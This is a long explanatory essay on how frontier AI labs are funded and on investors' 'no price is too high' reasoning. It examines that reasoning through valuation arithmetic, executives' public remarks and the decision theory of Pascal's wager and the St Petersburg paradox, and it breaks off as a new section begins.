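# Unbounded-payoff reasoning among AI investors and its effect on the race between labs

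## How AI labs are funded and what their investors buy

Unbounded-payoff reasoning means justifying an investment by a prize treated as infinite, or so large that price and probability hardly matter. Some investors in artificial intelligence (AI) reason this way about frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The prize is the profit from transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, or from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. These investors argue that if a lab might capture that profit, almost any price for a stake in the lab is worth paying.

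Even if the unbounded-payoff argument is unsound, it could have changed how much money labs get, and how fast and how carefully they work, because a bad argument can still move a great deal of money. Judging either its soundness or its effect requires some fairly ordinary finance: who the backers are, what exactly they buy, and how anyone prices a profit that may never come.

### The backers

In a funding round, a company sells newly created shares to a group of investors. Anthropic's round of May 2026 included nearly every kind of investor. Anthropic (2026) named venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Lightspeed, hedge funds such as Coatue and D1, the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek, the mutual-fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, Amazon, and the chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

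A venture fund pools money from pension schemes, universities and rich families, buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them years later for many times what it paid. If it invests in an AI lab that succeeds, its clients get most of the gain and its managers keep a cut, often about a fifth. The clients lose what they put in if the lab fails. The managers lose future fees and some reputation, but they don't repay a fifth of the loss, so they have more reason than their clients to favour long shots. Hedge funds charge in much the same way, but they trade listed shares as well as private ones and can bet on prices falling.

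Sovereign funds invest a state's money. GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, so a loss on its Anthropic investment would reduce national savings. A government may also want benefits other than financial returns, such as data centers in its own country.

The motives of large technology companies are the hardest to infer, because profit on the shares is only part of what these backers get. Microsoft's October 2025 deal with OpenAI left it with 27% of the company. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, a right that extends to AGI subject to verification by an independent panel. Other backers gain as suppliers. Quartz (2026) described a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, about "circular" deals in which chipmakers and cloud companies take stakes in labs that then commit to buying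 chips or computing power from them for years. Part of the investment thus comes back as sales. If the lab fails, such a backer loses both its stake and a big customer, and may be left with data centers it built for that customer. A high price paid by Amazon or Nvidia for a lab's shares is therefore poor evidence of what either company believes about AGI.

Philanthropic funders hope that the technology turns out better for people than it would have otherwise, so a lab could make a fortune and still fail its donors. Donors to a nonprofit get no shares and can lose no more than their gift. Philanthropic and financial interests can also mix. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, came out of the 2025 restructuring with a stake of about 26%, so its future budget now depends on the share price.

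Members of the public also invest in AI labs. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, had listed in June, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been listed for two decades. SpaceX and Alphabet also have other businesses, such as rockets and search, so their shareholders would lose only part of their money if the lab failed. OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks before any listing, IT Brief UK reported. Many people must also own part of a lab through a pension or an index fund without having any view about AGI.

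Unlike the other funders, a bank that lends to a lab gets back only its money plus interest, however successful the lab becomes, and loses some or all of the loan if the lab can't pay. When OpenAI announced a credit facility, which is a standing right to borrow up to a limit, it said that many of the banks providing it were also its customers.

### What a share carries

A share is a claim on a fraction of a company's future profit, which is what remains after the company pays its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders can make money from dividends, which are cash payments out of profit, or by selling their shares. Anthropic plans no dividends, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of its prospectus. For now, its shareholders gain only if they can sell their shares for more than they paid. This makes it harder to infer investors'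 beliefs from share prices, because an investor can profit from other people's belief in AGI without sharing it.

Shares may also carry votes, though shares in the labs often carry few. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing, ordinary Class A shares have one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to "strategic business partners", have the same claim on profit but almost no votes. A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the general voting power and no claim on profit. A trust of financially disinterested people holds Class T shares, which also carry no claim on profit but generally let the trust choose a majority of the board. Investors who put up nearly all the money therefore can't simply outvote the founders to make the company go faster or slower.

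The legal form weakens the claim a little further. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' money against a stated public purpose. (OpenAI formerly went further and capped what investors could earn.)

### Valuation and dilution

A company's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by the price of its latest shares. In the May round, Anthropic sold $65 billion of new shares at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the cash raised. Its "pre-money" valuation, which excludes that cash, was therefore $900 billion, and the new investors got 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7%.

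Headlines may give a lab's valuation before or after new investment is added. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. A month later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported a valuation that included the new investment. That figure is the same $730 billion plus the $122 billion raised, so the price of the existing company had not changed. A round's headline sum can also be well above what the lab can spend that year. Of the $50 billion that Amazon agreed to invest, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

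Investors paid $65 billion for a fifteenth of Anthropic, and its $965 billion valuation assumes that every other share would sell for the same price. That price can change within hours. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by early afternoon, CBS News reported, though the company itself had presumably changed little.

A funding round dilutes the stakes of existing shareholders. Someone who held 10% of Anthropic before the May round and bought nothing in it had about 9.3% afterward. The stake was still worth $90 billion on paper, because the company's valuation rose from $900 billion to $965 billion, but it carried a smaller share of any later gains. A lab that needs many more rounds will dilute its early backers many times, and five rounds that each sell a tenth of the company turn a 10% stake into 5.9%. This may be no loss to an investor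 who cares about the $90 billion, but one who invested for a share of an enormous prize loses two fifths of that share.

### Pricing a profit that is late and uncertain

Money later is worth less than money now, because money now can earn a return in the meantime. Discounting means calculating what a future sum is worth today. At 10% a year, $1,000 due in ten years is worth about $386 today, since $386 invested at 10% grows to $1,000 in ten years. In general, a sum X due in t years is worth X/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly rate. The rate matters a lot over long periods. At 30%, the same $1,000 is worth only about $73 today.

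Investors can value an uncertain bet by its expected value, the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ticket has a one in ten chance of paying $150 and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is 0.1 × $150 + 0.9 × $0, or $15. The ticket is therefore a good buy on average at $10 and a bad one at $20, although nine in ten buyers lose their money at either price. As long as the prize is finite, the bet stops being worth making above some price.

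These factors can be combined for an imaginary lab that has a 5% chance of being worth $10 trillion in ten years and will otherwise be worthless. Its expected value is $500 billion, or about $193 billion today when discounted at 10% a year. The discount rate should cover only waiting and general market risk. Raising it because the lab will probably fail would count that risk twice, since the 5% already includes it. A 1% stake is then worth $1.9 billion, or about $1.2 billion if later rounds will dilute it to 0.6%. Anyone who pays more than that must believe in a bigger prize, better odds, an earlier date or less dilution. Investors who use unbounded-payoff reasoning are in effect claiming that the prize is so big that the odds, date and dilution hardly matter.

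### Why the argument works for shares and not for loans

A shareholder can lose at most the price of the shares, because the law doesn't make shareholders pay a failed company's debts, while the possible gain has no fixed limit. A lender can also lose the whole loan, although lenders are paid before shareholders and can sometimes seize property pledged as collateral. The loan contract limits how much a lender can gain.

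Lenders need much better odds than shareholders to break even on a risky lab. If an investor lends $100 for a year at 10% to a lab that will either succeed or leave nothing behind, the investor gets back $110 or nothing, and needs about a 91% chance of success to break even on average. If the investor instead buys $100 of shares that rise a hundredfold on success, the shares end up worth $10,000 or nothing, and a 1% chance is enough. If the payoff from success doubles, the shareholder's threshold falls to 0.5%, but the lender's stays at about 91% because the lender gets none of the extra. An investor who reasons from the size of the payoff should therefore prefer shares to loans.

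Labs and their suppliers still have reasons to borrow. Selling shares can be "costly and dilutive" for long-lived projects with heavy equipment, according to *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin by BIS economists (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). The bulletin describes a growing role for private credit, meaning loans that specialised funds negotiate directly with companies and hold until repayment. Much of the borrowing is done by the firms that build data centers rather than by the labs. A second BIS piece, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, uses "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work like debt but mostly sit outside the big cloud companies' own balance sheets. In these arrangements, private credit vehicles and insurers supply money, and banks back the vehicles.

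Aldasoro and colleagues also found that private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1, for loans of about the same length. Lenders seemed to consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, even though share prices implied extraordinary profits. They conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the earnings.

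The loan rates and the share prices could both be right. A company with an average chance of going bust and a small chance of gigantic success would pay an ordinary interest rate and still have very expensive shares, for the reason given in the $100 example. The comparison is also loose, because its "AI firms" include big data and cloud companies and the average loan was $169 million, which is small for a frontier lab. The loan rates do suggest that private lenders are not factoring a possible gigantic success into what they charge, as one would expect of lenders.

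Some contracts combine debt and equity. A convertible note begins as a loan and can turn into shares, so its holder has a lender's protection at first and the chance of a shareholder's gain later. Mowshowitz interprets an accounting loss of some $80 billion at Anthropic as the result of a rise in its share price, because the company owed its noteholders shares and accounting rules count the increase in those shares' value as a cost.

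### Racing, and the chain from belief to speed

Here, "racing" means developing AI faster than a lab would choose to if its rivals also slowed down. A lab that would go just as fast with no rivals, because customers are waiting or because its founders think sooner is better, is not racing in this sense. People in the AI business use "race" more loosely. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave Anthropic "pole position in the AI 'race'", meaning it was ahead commercially, largely because it focused early on business customers.

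The definition depends on what a lab would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, so there is little direct evidence. Anthropic's prospectus offers a little. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to get AI to improve its own successors. A racing lab would be expected to write something close to this. But such statements are easy to make, and they don't show whether investors have anything to do with the company's position.

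For investors' reasoning to matter to the race, a chain of causes has to hold:

belief about the prize → willingness to pay → money available to labs → spending → speed and safety

Investors' belief in a vast prize may not increase a lab's spending. They may refuse to pay a high price for shares if they doubt that this lab will win the prize or that shareholders would get to keep it. Their willingness to pay may add little to the lab's funds if customers, suppliers and lenders would have provided the money anyway. The lab may also leave much of what it raises unspent. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it in October 2026. But it had also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and investors' cash presumably made that promise easier for suppliers to accept.

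The link from spending to speed and safety is the least certain, because a lab can spend the same money on either. In the press release for its May funding round, Anthropic listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) first among the uses of the money, ahead of more computing power. A press release is weak evidence of a lab's actual budget, but a richer lab can afford more safety work, and a poorer one may cut it first. More money could make a lab both faster and more careful, but it could also make its rivals hurry.

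Each step also has ordinary explanations: revenue is growing, competitors are close behind, and governments want their own country's labs to win. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because Alphabet can pay for much of its work from advertising profits, although Axios reported in June that Google was also planning to raise $80 billion for AI. If DeepMind moves at about the same pace as labs that depend on outside capital, investors' beliefs about unbounded payoffs look less important, unless Google is hurrying only to keep up with labs funded by investors who hold those beliefs.

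## The argument that no price is too high

People who say that almost any price is worth paying for a share of an AI lab rarely write the argument out in full. It needs roughly six premises:

1. AGI would be worth more than any sum that anyone could now invest in it.
2. The chance that it arrives soon enough to pay today's investors isn't negligible.
3. One of today's labs may be the one that builds it.
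4. An investor can own part of the lab that wins.
5. The owners of that lab will keep enough of the value it creates.
6. The most an investor can lose is the price of the stake.

The conclusion is that an investor should pay whatever it costs to get in.

*Will all this AI investment pay off?*, an undated blog post by Sergey, comes close to stating all of this. It responds to an online exchange between a hedge-fund manager, who thinks AI revenue is far too small to justify the spending, and someone called Daniel, who expects AGI to be the most valuable thing ever. AGI here means technology that automates all human labour and makes scientific advances beyond anything people can now imagine. If that is worth a quadrillion dollars (a thousand trillion), or ten quadrillion, then any investment that leads to it looks cheap.

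Sergey then guesses the odds of everything else that has to go right. The estimates are a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, when investors' patience with companies like OpenAI might run out, and a 20% chance that any given one of five leading labs wins. They also include an 80% chance that humanity survives, a 90% chance that money still matters afterward, and a 20% chance that governments let the owners keep enough to justify the investment. Multiplied together, these come to about 2%.

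The inputs are guesses, as Sergey admits, but multiplying them is useful because it shows which guesses matter. If the chance of AGI by 2040 goes up from 70% to 95%, the result only rises from 2% to 2.7%. If instead the owners are certain to keep enough of the value, it rises from 2% to 10%. Being very confident about AGI therefore does little to show that shares in a given lab will pay off, because most of the doubt is about which lab wins and what its shareholders get.

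A different problem with the premise about losses is that the most a shareholder can lose rises with the price paid. Someone who pays $100 billion can lose a hundred times as much as someone who pays $1 billion. So a capped loss is a good reason to make a small bet on a long shot, but it can't be a reason to invest no matter how high the price is.

### Infinite, unlimited and merely enormous prizes

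Whether the conclusion follows depends on how large the prize is assumed to be, and people who make the argument tend to be vague about this.

If the prize is literally infinite, any chance above zero gives the bet an infinite expected value, so the price, the odds and the date stop mattering. Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is eternal life, has the same structure, and decision theorists have raised many objections to it. An infinite prize is also an odd thing to expect from a company, because its profit can't exceed what its customers are able to pay.

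A more common version of the argument gives the prize no stated upper limit. This sounds more modest than calling the prize infinite, but it is harder to dispute because there is no number to check. If a critic objects that shareholders will keep only a thousandth of the value, the believer can reply that a thousandth of something so big is still a fortune. An investor who won't put a figure on the prize also can't say what price would be too high, and so in practice acts as if the prize were infinite.

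If the prize is very large but finite, the highest price worth paying can be lower than one might expect. Suppose the winning lab's owners kept $100 trillion, a tenth of Sergey's quadrillion. A 2% chance of that has an expected value of $2 trillion, or about $530 billion in 2026 if the money arrives in 2040 and the discount rate is 10% a year. That is well below the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026. An investor with these beliefs should have turned the shares down, unless the lab's ordinary business was worth the other $435 billion. If the prize were ten times larger, the same investor should have bought eagerly. The decision depends largely on the size of the prize, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

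The best-known statement of the argument switches between these versions within a sentence. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, discussed AI spending as a "Pascal's bet" on October 31, 2024, in *Ep19. State of Venture, AI Scaling, Elections* of BG2, the podcast he hosts with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley. He asked listeners to suppose that the upside of AI "is infinite, is eternal, right, is some really big outcome". He was speaking in conversation, so it would be unfair to hold him to "infinite", but the comparison with Pascal depends on an infinite payoff. If the prize is only "some really big outcome", whether the bet is worth making depends on its odds and price.

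Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, offered a finite version of the argument in the same week. Business Insider reported that he expected AI 10,000 times as powerful as the human brain by 2035, at a cost of $9 trillion in capital spending, which he called "not too big, maybe too small". Vulcan Post quoted him as starting from the estimate of the "most negative" critics, who thought that perhaps only 5% of such an AI would prove useful. In Gerstner's retelling on BG2, replacing 5% of the world's workers would save about $9 trillion a year, so the spending would pay for itself in one year.

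This is at least a calculation, with a cost, a benefit and a payback period. But Gerstner, in retelling it, asks the listener to imagine a single enterprise that employs everyone on Earth. In reality, the saved wages would go first to millions of separate employers, and AI companies would get only what they could charge those employers. If AI companies collected a tenth of the savings as profit, the payback period would be ten years instead of one. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the superintelligence is never built. Gurley was unimpressed by the $9 trillion figure and suggested that its main merit was being larger than anyone else's.

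### Defensive spending

Gerstner was talking about what a handful of very large technology companies should do with their cash, though his remark is often taken to be about investors buying into labs. The companies could buy back shares, pay a dividend or buy GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. His second reason for buying the chips was that "all your competitors are doing it".

That second reason doesn't depend on AGI. A company spends defensively when it fears losing a business it already has. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and thinks that falling behind in AI would add ten percentage points to its chance of being wiped out. It could sensibly spend up to $200 billion to avoid that, even if AI never earned it any new profit. Defensive spending can be enormous, but it is limited to the value of the existing business times the reduction in risk.

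Mark Zuckerberg has defended Meta's spending by citing both the danger of falling behind and the value of the prize. Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, reported his comments from September 2025, when Meta had committed at least $600 billion to US data centers and other infrastructure through 2028. Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that if superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be badly placed for what he thought would be the most important technology in history.

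But Zuckerberg limited the claim in ways that people rarely mention when they repeat it. He confined it to "a company like Meta", according to Sherwood News, and Windows Central quoted him as adding "We're not at risk of going out of business". He also told his interviewer that a collapse was a real possibility, given what had happened with railways and the dot-com boom, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were more exposed because they had to keep raising money. Meta could make this bet because it could survive losing it. This is a weaker claim than that no price is too high, and it gives little support to investing in a lab without Meta's advertising profits.

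Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made a similar comparison earlier. Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Transcript* (2024) records him saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". His reason was that surplus data centers would last a long time and could serve Alphabet's other businesses. Overinvesting would then cost Alphabet little, so the argument would work even if the prize were quite modest. Alphabet's capital spending in that quarter was $13 billion, and the argument gets weaker as spending grows, because there must be a limit to how much spare computing power search and video can absorb.

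The most extreme remark is also the most poorly sourced. Larry Page, the Google co-founder, supposedly said that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. The story is second-hand and usually comes through the investor Gavin Baker. Ground News' *Ultimately, the People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution* repeats it without giving a place or date. If Page did say it, he was willing to risk a whole company, which goes further than Zuckerberg or Pichai. But a founder's private remark doesn't determine Alphabet's budget, and the people who set that budget describe it very differently.

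### Ordinary forecasts and outright rejection

In March 2026, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company decides where to put its computing power by asking what each investment will yield, which is ordinary capital budgeting. Ashkenazi said some projects are near-term and fairly certain, while others are long-term experiments (Ashkenazi, 2026, *Anat Ashkenazi Morgan Stanley Transcript*). When Pichai defended the spending in July, he pointed to results Alphabet already had, including 82% growth in cloud revenue over a year (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

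Some venture capitalists also argue from present demand. In remarks transcribed by StationLM, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz contrasted AI with the internet boom, when investors paid for optical fiber that nobody used. "This time there are no dark GPUs", he said, meaning that customers are using all the chips. Full use today doesn't prove that the chips will earn back their cost, but the claim can be checked, and it doesn't depend on any beliefs about AGI.

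Gurley immediately rejected Gerstner's Pascal argument. If that was truly what everyone was thinking, he said on BG2, "that's exactly how you would go over the top". Investors who compare price with expected profit will stop buying at some point, but those who think the prize makes price irrelevant have no such limit, so a market full of them will overshoot even if AI is as important as they believe. Gerstner agreed that some companies might never see a return, and that they might have paid less by waiting for the technology to get cheaper, but he didn't expect anyone to slow down.

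By June 2026, Gerstner sounded more like an ordinary investor. *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*, edited by the Transcript Desk, records his conversation with Baker and two colleagues two days before SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. They went through the company business by business. Baker cited an estimate from Gerstner's firm that one of SpaceX's data centers was earning 55% a year, while borrowing the money to build it might cost 6% to 8%. Gerstner asked "what is the distribution of future probabilities?", a question about expected value. He also said the big uncertainty at the start of the year had been whether AI revenue would show up, and that it had.

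Some of the older reasoning remained. Baker added up what Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX might raise, got about $250 billion, and called it a very reasonable bet because it was only 1% of the combined market value of the seven biggest US technology companies. That comparison shows that the market can afford the bet, but whether the bet is good depends on what the $250 billion buys.

Son has stayed closest to the original argument. In July 2026 he told an audience in Tokyo that AI would need about $5 trillion of investment a year, and Ono (2026), in *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*, quoted him calling it "a foolish question" to ask whether AI was a bubble. According to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, he said the sum would be "a rounding error" if AI revenue reached 20% of global GDP by 2040, but didn't explain where either number came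 from. If world output were $200 trillion by then, AI revenue would be $40 trillion and the spending would be an eighth of that, which might still be good business but is too large a share to be a rounding error.

Son's written target is more sober than the speech. *CEO Message*, his letter to SoftBank's shareholders (Son, 2026), sets a goal of raising the company's net assets from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042. That requires growth of about 18% a year for 16 years, which is very ambitious for a company of that size but slower than the 25-fold growth Son reports for the previous 16 years. Even the most enthusiastic large investor in AI is therefore forecasting, in writing, a finite return by a specific date.

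### Conviction, fees and fear of dismissal

None of these statements is a reliable guide to what the speaker believes, because people with quite different motives could have made them.

Fund managers' fees are one such motive. Jamin Ball, a partner at Gerstner's firm, explained on BG2 that venture managers typically charge clients 2% of the fund every year and take a fifth of any profit. When funds were small, the managers got rich only if the investments did well. A $100 million fund that tripled its money would bring in $2 million a year in fees and $40 million as a share of the profit. A $4 billion fund brings in $80 million a year in fees however its investments perform. Its managers do well by investing the money quickly and raising another fund, and the belief that price hardly matters makes this much easier.

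Fees can't fully explain the argument, though. Ball complained partly that venture firms had failed to learn from 2021, when they overpaid for all sorts of companies without appealing to AGI. The fee motive would lead to high prices for whatever is in fashion, so it explains why managers might welcome the argument better than it explains why anyone came up with it. It also fits Gerstner rather poorly, since the podcast named Altimeter among the firms that had made their funds smaller.

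Son gains if the shares he already holds rise in price. SoftBank's Vision Fund made a profit of $46 billion in the year to March 2026, and roughly $45 billion of it came from OpenAI, according to TechCentral.ie's *SoftBank's Vision Fund posts $46bn profit thanks to OpenAI* (2026). Most of that was a rise in the value of shares that SoftBank still owned, so it depended on other people continuing to accept a high price. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) reported that the gains also made SoftBank more confident about betting further on OpenAI. Son had a reason to promote SoftBank's own shares as well, since his letter to shareholders complained that the stock market valued the company at only half of its net assets. In the same annual report, Clavel (2026), in *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, wrote that investors everywhere "are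 racing to participate". Their eagerness is a reason to buy only if they are right, or if they will pay even more later.

Still, SoftBank's actions are hard to explain as salesmanship. It sold its stake in Nvidia to free up money for AI, Ono reported, and it took out a $40 billion bridge loan to help pay for an OpenAI investment that The Next Web expected to pass $60 billion by the end of 2026. Someone who only wanted to talk up a holding wouldn't need to borrow so heavily to enlarge it. Son was also saying much the same before most of those gains. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, quoted him on his mission to create superintelligence: "I am super serious about it". He probably is, but he was presumably also serious about WeWork, the office-rental company that SoftBank backed and that went bankrupt.

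Chief executives may also spend to keep their jobs. Sergey quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson as saying that the head of a technology company has to invest in AI whether or not it pays, because "if you don't, you will get fired today". If Thompson is right, a company's AI budget is very weak evidence of what its chief executive expects from AGI. This explanation fits Pichai, whom Alphabet's board hired and could replace, better than Zuckerberg, who controls 61% of Meta's votes by Fortune's count. Zuckerberg may worry about Meta's future, but other shareholders can't vote him out for spending too little.

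A general cutback in AI spending would help distinguish these motives. A chief executive who had been spending only to avoid looking left behind could then safely cut too, but one who believed in a vast prize would see a chance to get ahead while chips were cheap.

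## What an infinite payoff implies for price and stake

People who say that no price is too high are making a claim about how to choose under uncertainty. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about such claims since the 17th century, mostly using bets on God's existence and on coin tosses as examples. Two of their questions matter to an investor: whether a huge prize can justify any price, and how much of one's money to put on a bet worth taking.

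### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet, without trying to prove that God exists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the argument has three premises. First, the reward for wagering on God is infinite if God exists, while every other outcome is finite. Second, a rational person gives God's existence some probability above zero. Third, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is expected value measured by how much the person cares about each outcome instead of in money.

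If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of having wagered on a God who doesn't, the expected utility of wagering is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

Any positive number times infinity is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change that. Not wagering has a finite expected utility, so wagering has the higher expected utility for any positive p, however small.

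Suppose that a share in an AI lab costs c and carries a probability p of an infinite gain. Its expected value is p × ∞ − c, which is infinite. A 50% chance bought for $1 and a 1% chance bought for $100 billion therefore have the same expected value. An investor who goes by expected value alone would accept either and have no reason to prefer the first. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* gives the example of a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward. Anyone would prefer the 0.9 chance, but the two have the same expected value.

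An infinite prize also gives an investor no reason to buy today rather than do nothing. Someone who wagers on God only if a coin lands heads still has an infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is infinity. So does someone who wagers only after winning a lottery with a million tickets. Hájek argues that this may be true of anything a person could do, because almost any action leaves some chance of ending up wagering on God. By the same reasoning, an investor who keeps the money in the bank has an infinite expected value, since there is some chance of later buying or inheriting shares in the winning lab.

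One repair is to add a rule that, among options with infinite expected value, people should choose the one with the best chance of the prize. That puts 50% above 1%, but price still carries no weight. An investor following this rule should hand over an entire fortune to raise the chance from 1% to 1.0001%, unless the same money could buy a bigger increase from some other lab. (Pascal has a similar difficulty with rival gods who each promise eternal life.)

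Standard decision theory avoids these implications by ruling out infinite prizes. One of its usual axioms, continuity, requires that if someone ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the outcomes are $0, $1 and an infinite prize. A gamble with any chance of the prize is better than $1, and one with no chance of it is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as $1. An investor who broke the axiom this way would give up everything for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the prize. Nobody invests like this, including Gerstner, who made the comparison with Pascal but later asked about the probabilities.

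### Pascal's mugging

The problem remains even if the payoff is finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that the wager only has to persuade real people, and that some real person must assign the lowest positive probability to God's existence. A finite reward big enough to persuade that person will persuade everyone else too.

Pascal's mugging, a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom developed, shows where this reasoning leads. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance of this happening is one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over. Hájek and Jackson add that Pascal should go around offering his wallet to strangers, since any of them might, with some minuscule probability,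 give back far more than it is worth.

A startup founder could use the same trick on an investor. If the investor doubts the company will ever be worth $1 trillion, the founder can promise $1 quadrillion. As long as the investor's doubt grows more slowly than the promise, the bet's expected payoff rises with the size of the promise. The natural defence is to believe bigger promises less. Shapley (1972), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, argued along these lines about a gambling game with an infinite expected payoff. He argued that no rational person would believe the payoff would arrive, so refusing to play is not evidence against valuing money at face value.

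Another defence is to count the tiny chances on the other side. Hájek and Jackson mention the proposal that for every such mugger there might be another who rewards people for keeping their wallets. Similarly, an investor who counts a one-in-a-billion chance of a gigantic profit should also count small chances of gigantic harm from funding the lab, and it is hard to say what the total would be.

### The St Petersburg game

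A prize with no stated limit can give a bet an infinite expected value, just as an infinite prize can. In the St Petersburg game, for example, every possible prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite.

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in 1713. In the modern one, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss k, the player wins 2^k dollars, so heads on the first toss pays $2, heads on the second pays $4, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss k is 1/2^k. Every possible toss thus adds the same amount to the expected value:

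(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + … = ∞

An investor who looked only at expected value would pay any finite sum to play. But three players in four win $4 or less, and hardly anyone would pay even $25.

The game has a finite expected value if the bank can run out of money. Suppose the bank holds $1 trillion and pays everything it has if the player wins more than that. It can pay the full prize through toss 39, when the prize is about $550 billion, and those 39 tosses add $39 to the expected value. The chance of getting past toss 39 is about one in 550 billion, so the $1 trillion payout adds about $1.82, for a total of about $41.

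A bank with $1 quadrillion, a thousand times as much, would make the game worth about $51. An investor could be wrong about the biggest possible prize by a factor of a thousand and misprice the game by only a quarter. That is a comforting result, but it holds only because the odds in this game halve each time the prize doubles. If they fell more slowly, each doubling would add more than the last, and the limit on the prize would matter a great deal. If they fell faster, the expected value would be finite even with a bottomless bank. Someone who says that the upside of AI has no limit has therefore left out what the price depends on, namely how quickly the odds fall as the prize grows. (Venture capitalists have some data on this from past investments.)

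### Durand's growth stocks

In 1957 the economist David Durand showed that investors in quite ordinary companies could talk themselves into the same infinity. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing*, set out his derivation. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of D next year, the dividend will grow at a rate g forever, and investors discount future money at a rate r. If g is below r, the share is worth

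D / (r − g)

If a share's dividends grow forever at a constant rate below the discount rate, the share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the two rates. With a dividend of $1, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 7%, that is $1 divided by 0.01, or $100. If growth is 7.9%, it is $1 divided by 0.001, or $1,000. If growth is 8% or more, the value is infinite, because the dividends never end and each year's is worth at least as much today as the one before.

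Durand turned this into a coin game in which the chance of the game ending replaces the discount rate. At a rate of 8%, each toss has a 0.08/1.08 chance, or about 7.4%, of ending the game. The player collects $1 if the first toss doesn't end the game, $1.07 more if the second doesn't, and so on. The expected winnings equal the value of the share. They are infinite whenever the payments grow at least as fast as the chance of collecting them shrinks.

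The jump from $100 to $1,000 came from less than one percentage point of extra growth, and nobody can forecast growth that precisely. It also came from very distant dividends, since those paid in the first hundred years account for only about $88 of the $1,000. Graham (1957), a founder of value investing, quoted Durand's conclusion that the problem of appraising growth stocks "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution".

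Eisdorfer and Giaccotto are less pessimistic. They argue that the infinite price comes mainly from assuming that fast growth lasts forever, when success attracts competitors who pull a company's growth back toward that of the whole economy. In their model, a share has a finite price however fast the company is growing now, as long as its long-run growth stays below a ceiling. Using market data from 1927 to 2010 and assuming that growth shocks fade at once, they put that ceiling at 11.2% a year for a company of average risk by their measure. They say no company can grow that fast permanently.

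Even if transformative AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, as a believer could argue, the return on other investments would presumably rise too, which raises r along with g. A lab also can't forever outgrow the economy it sells to. An analyst would normally treat an infinite share price as a sign of a mistake in the model.

Székely and Richards (2004), in *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*, claim that investors could have avoided both the boom and the crash by applying this analysis. That claim is easy to make in hindsight, because investors in 1999 could have used Durand's formula to see that prices depended on extremely optimistic growth assumptions, but not to identify which companies would meet them.

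### What it costs to refuse the bet

There are three well-known ways to avoid paying a fortune for the St Petersburg game, and each has a price of its own.

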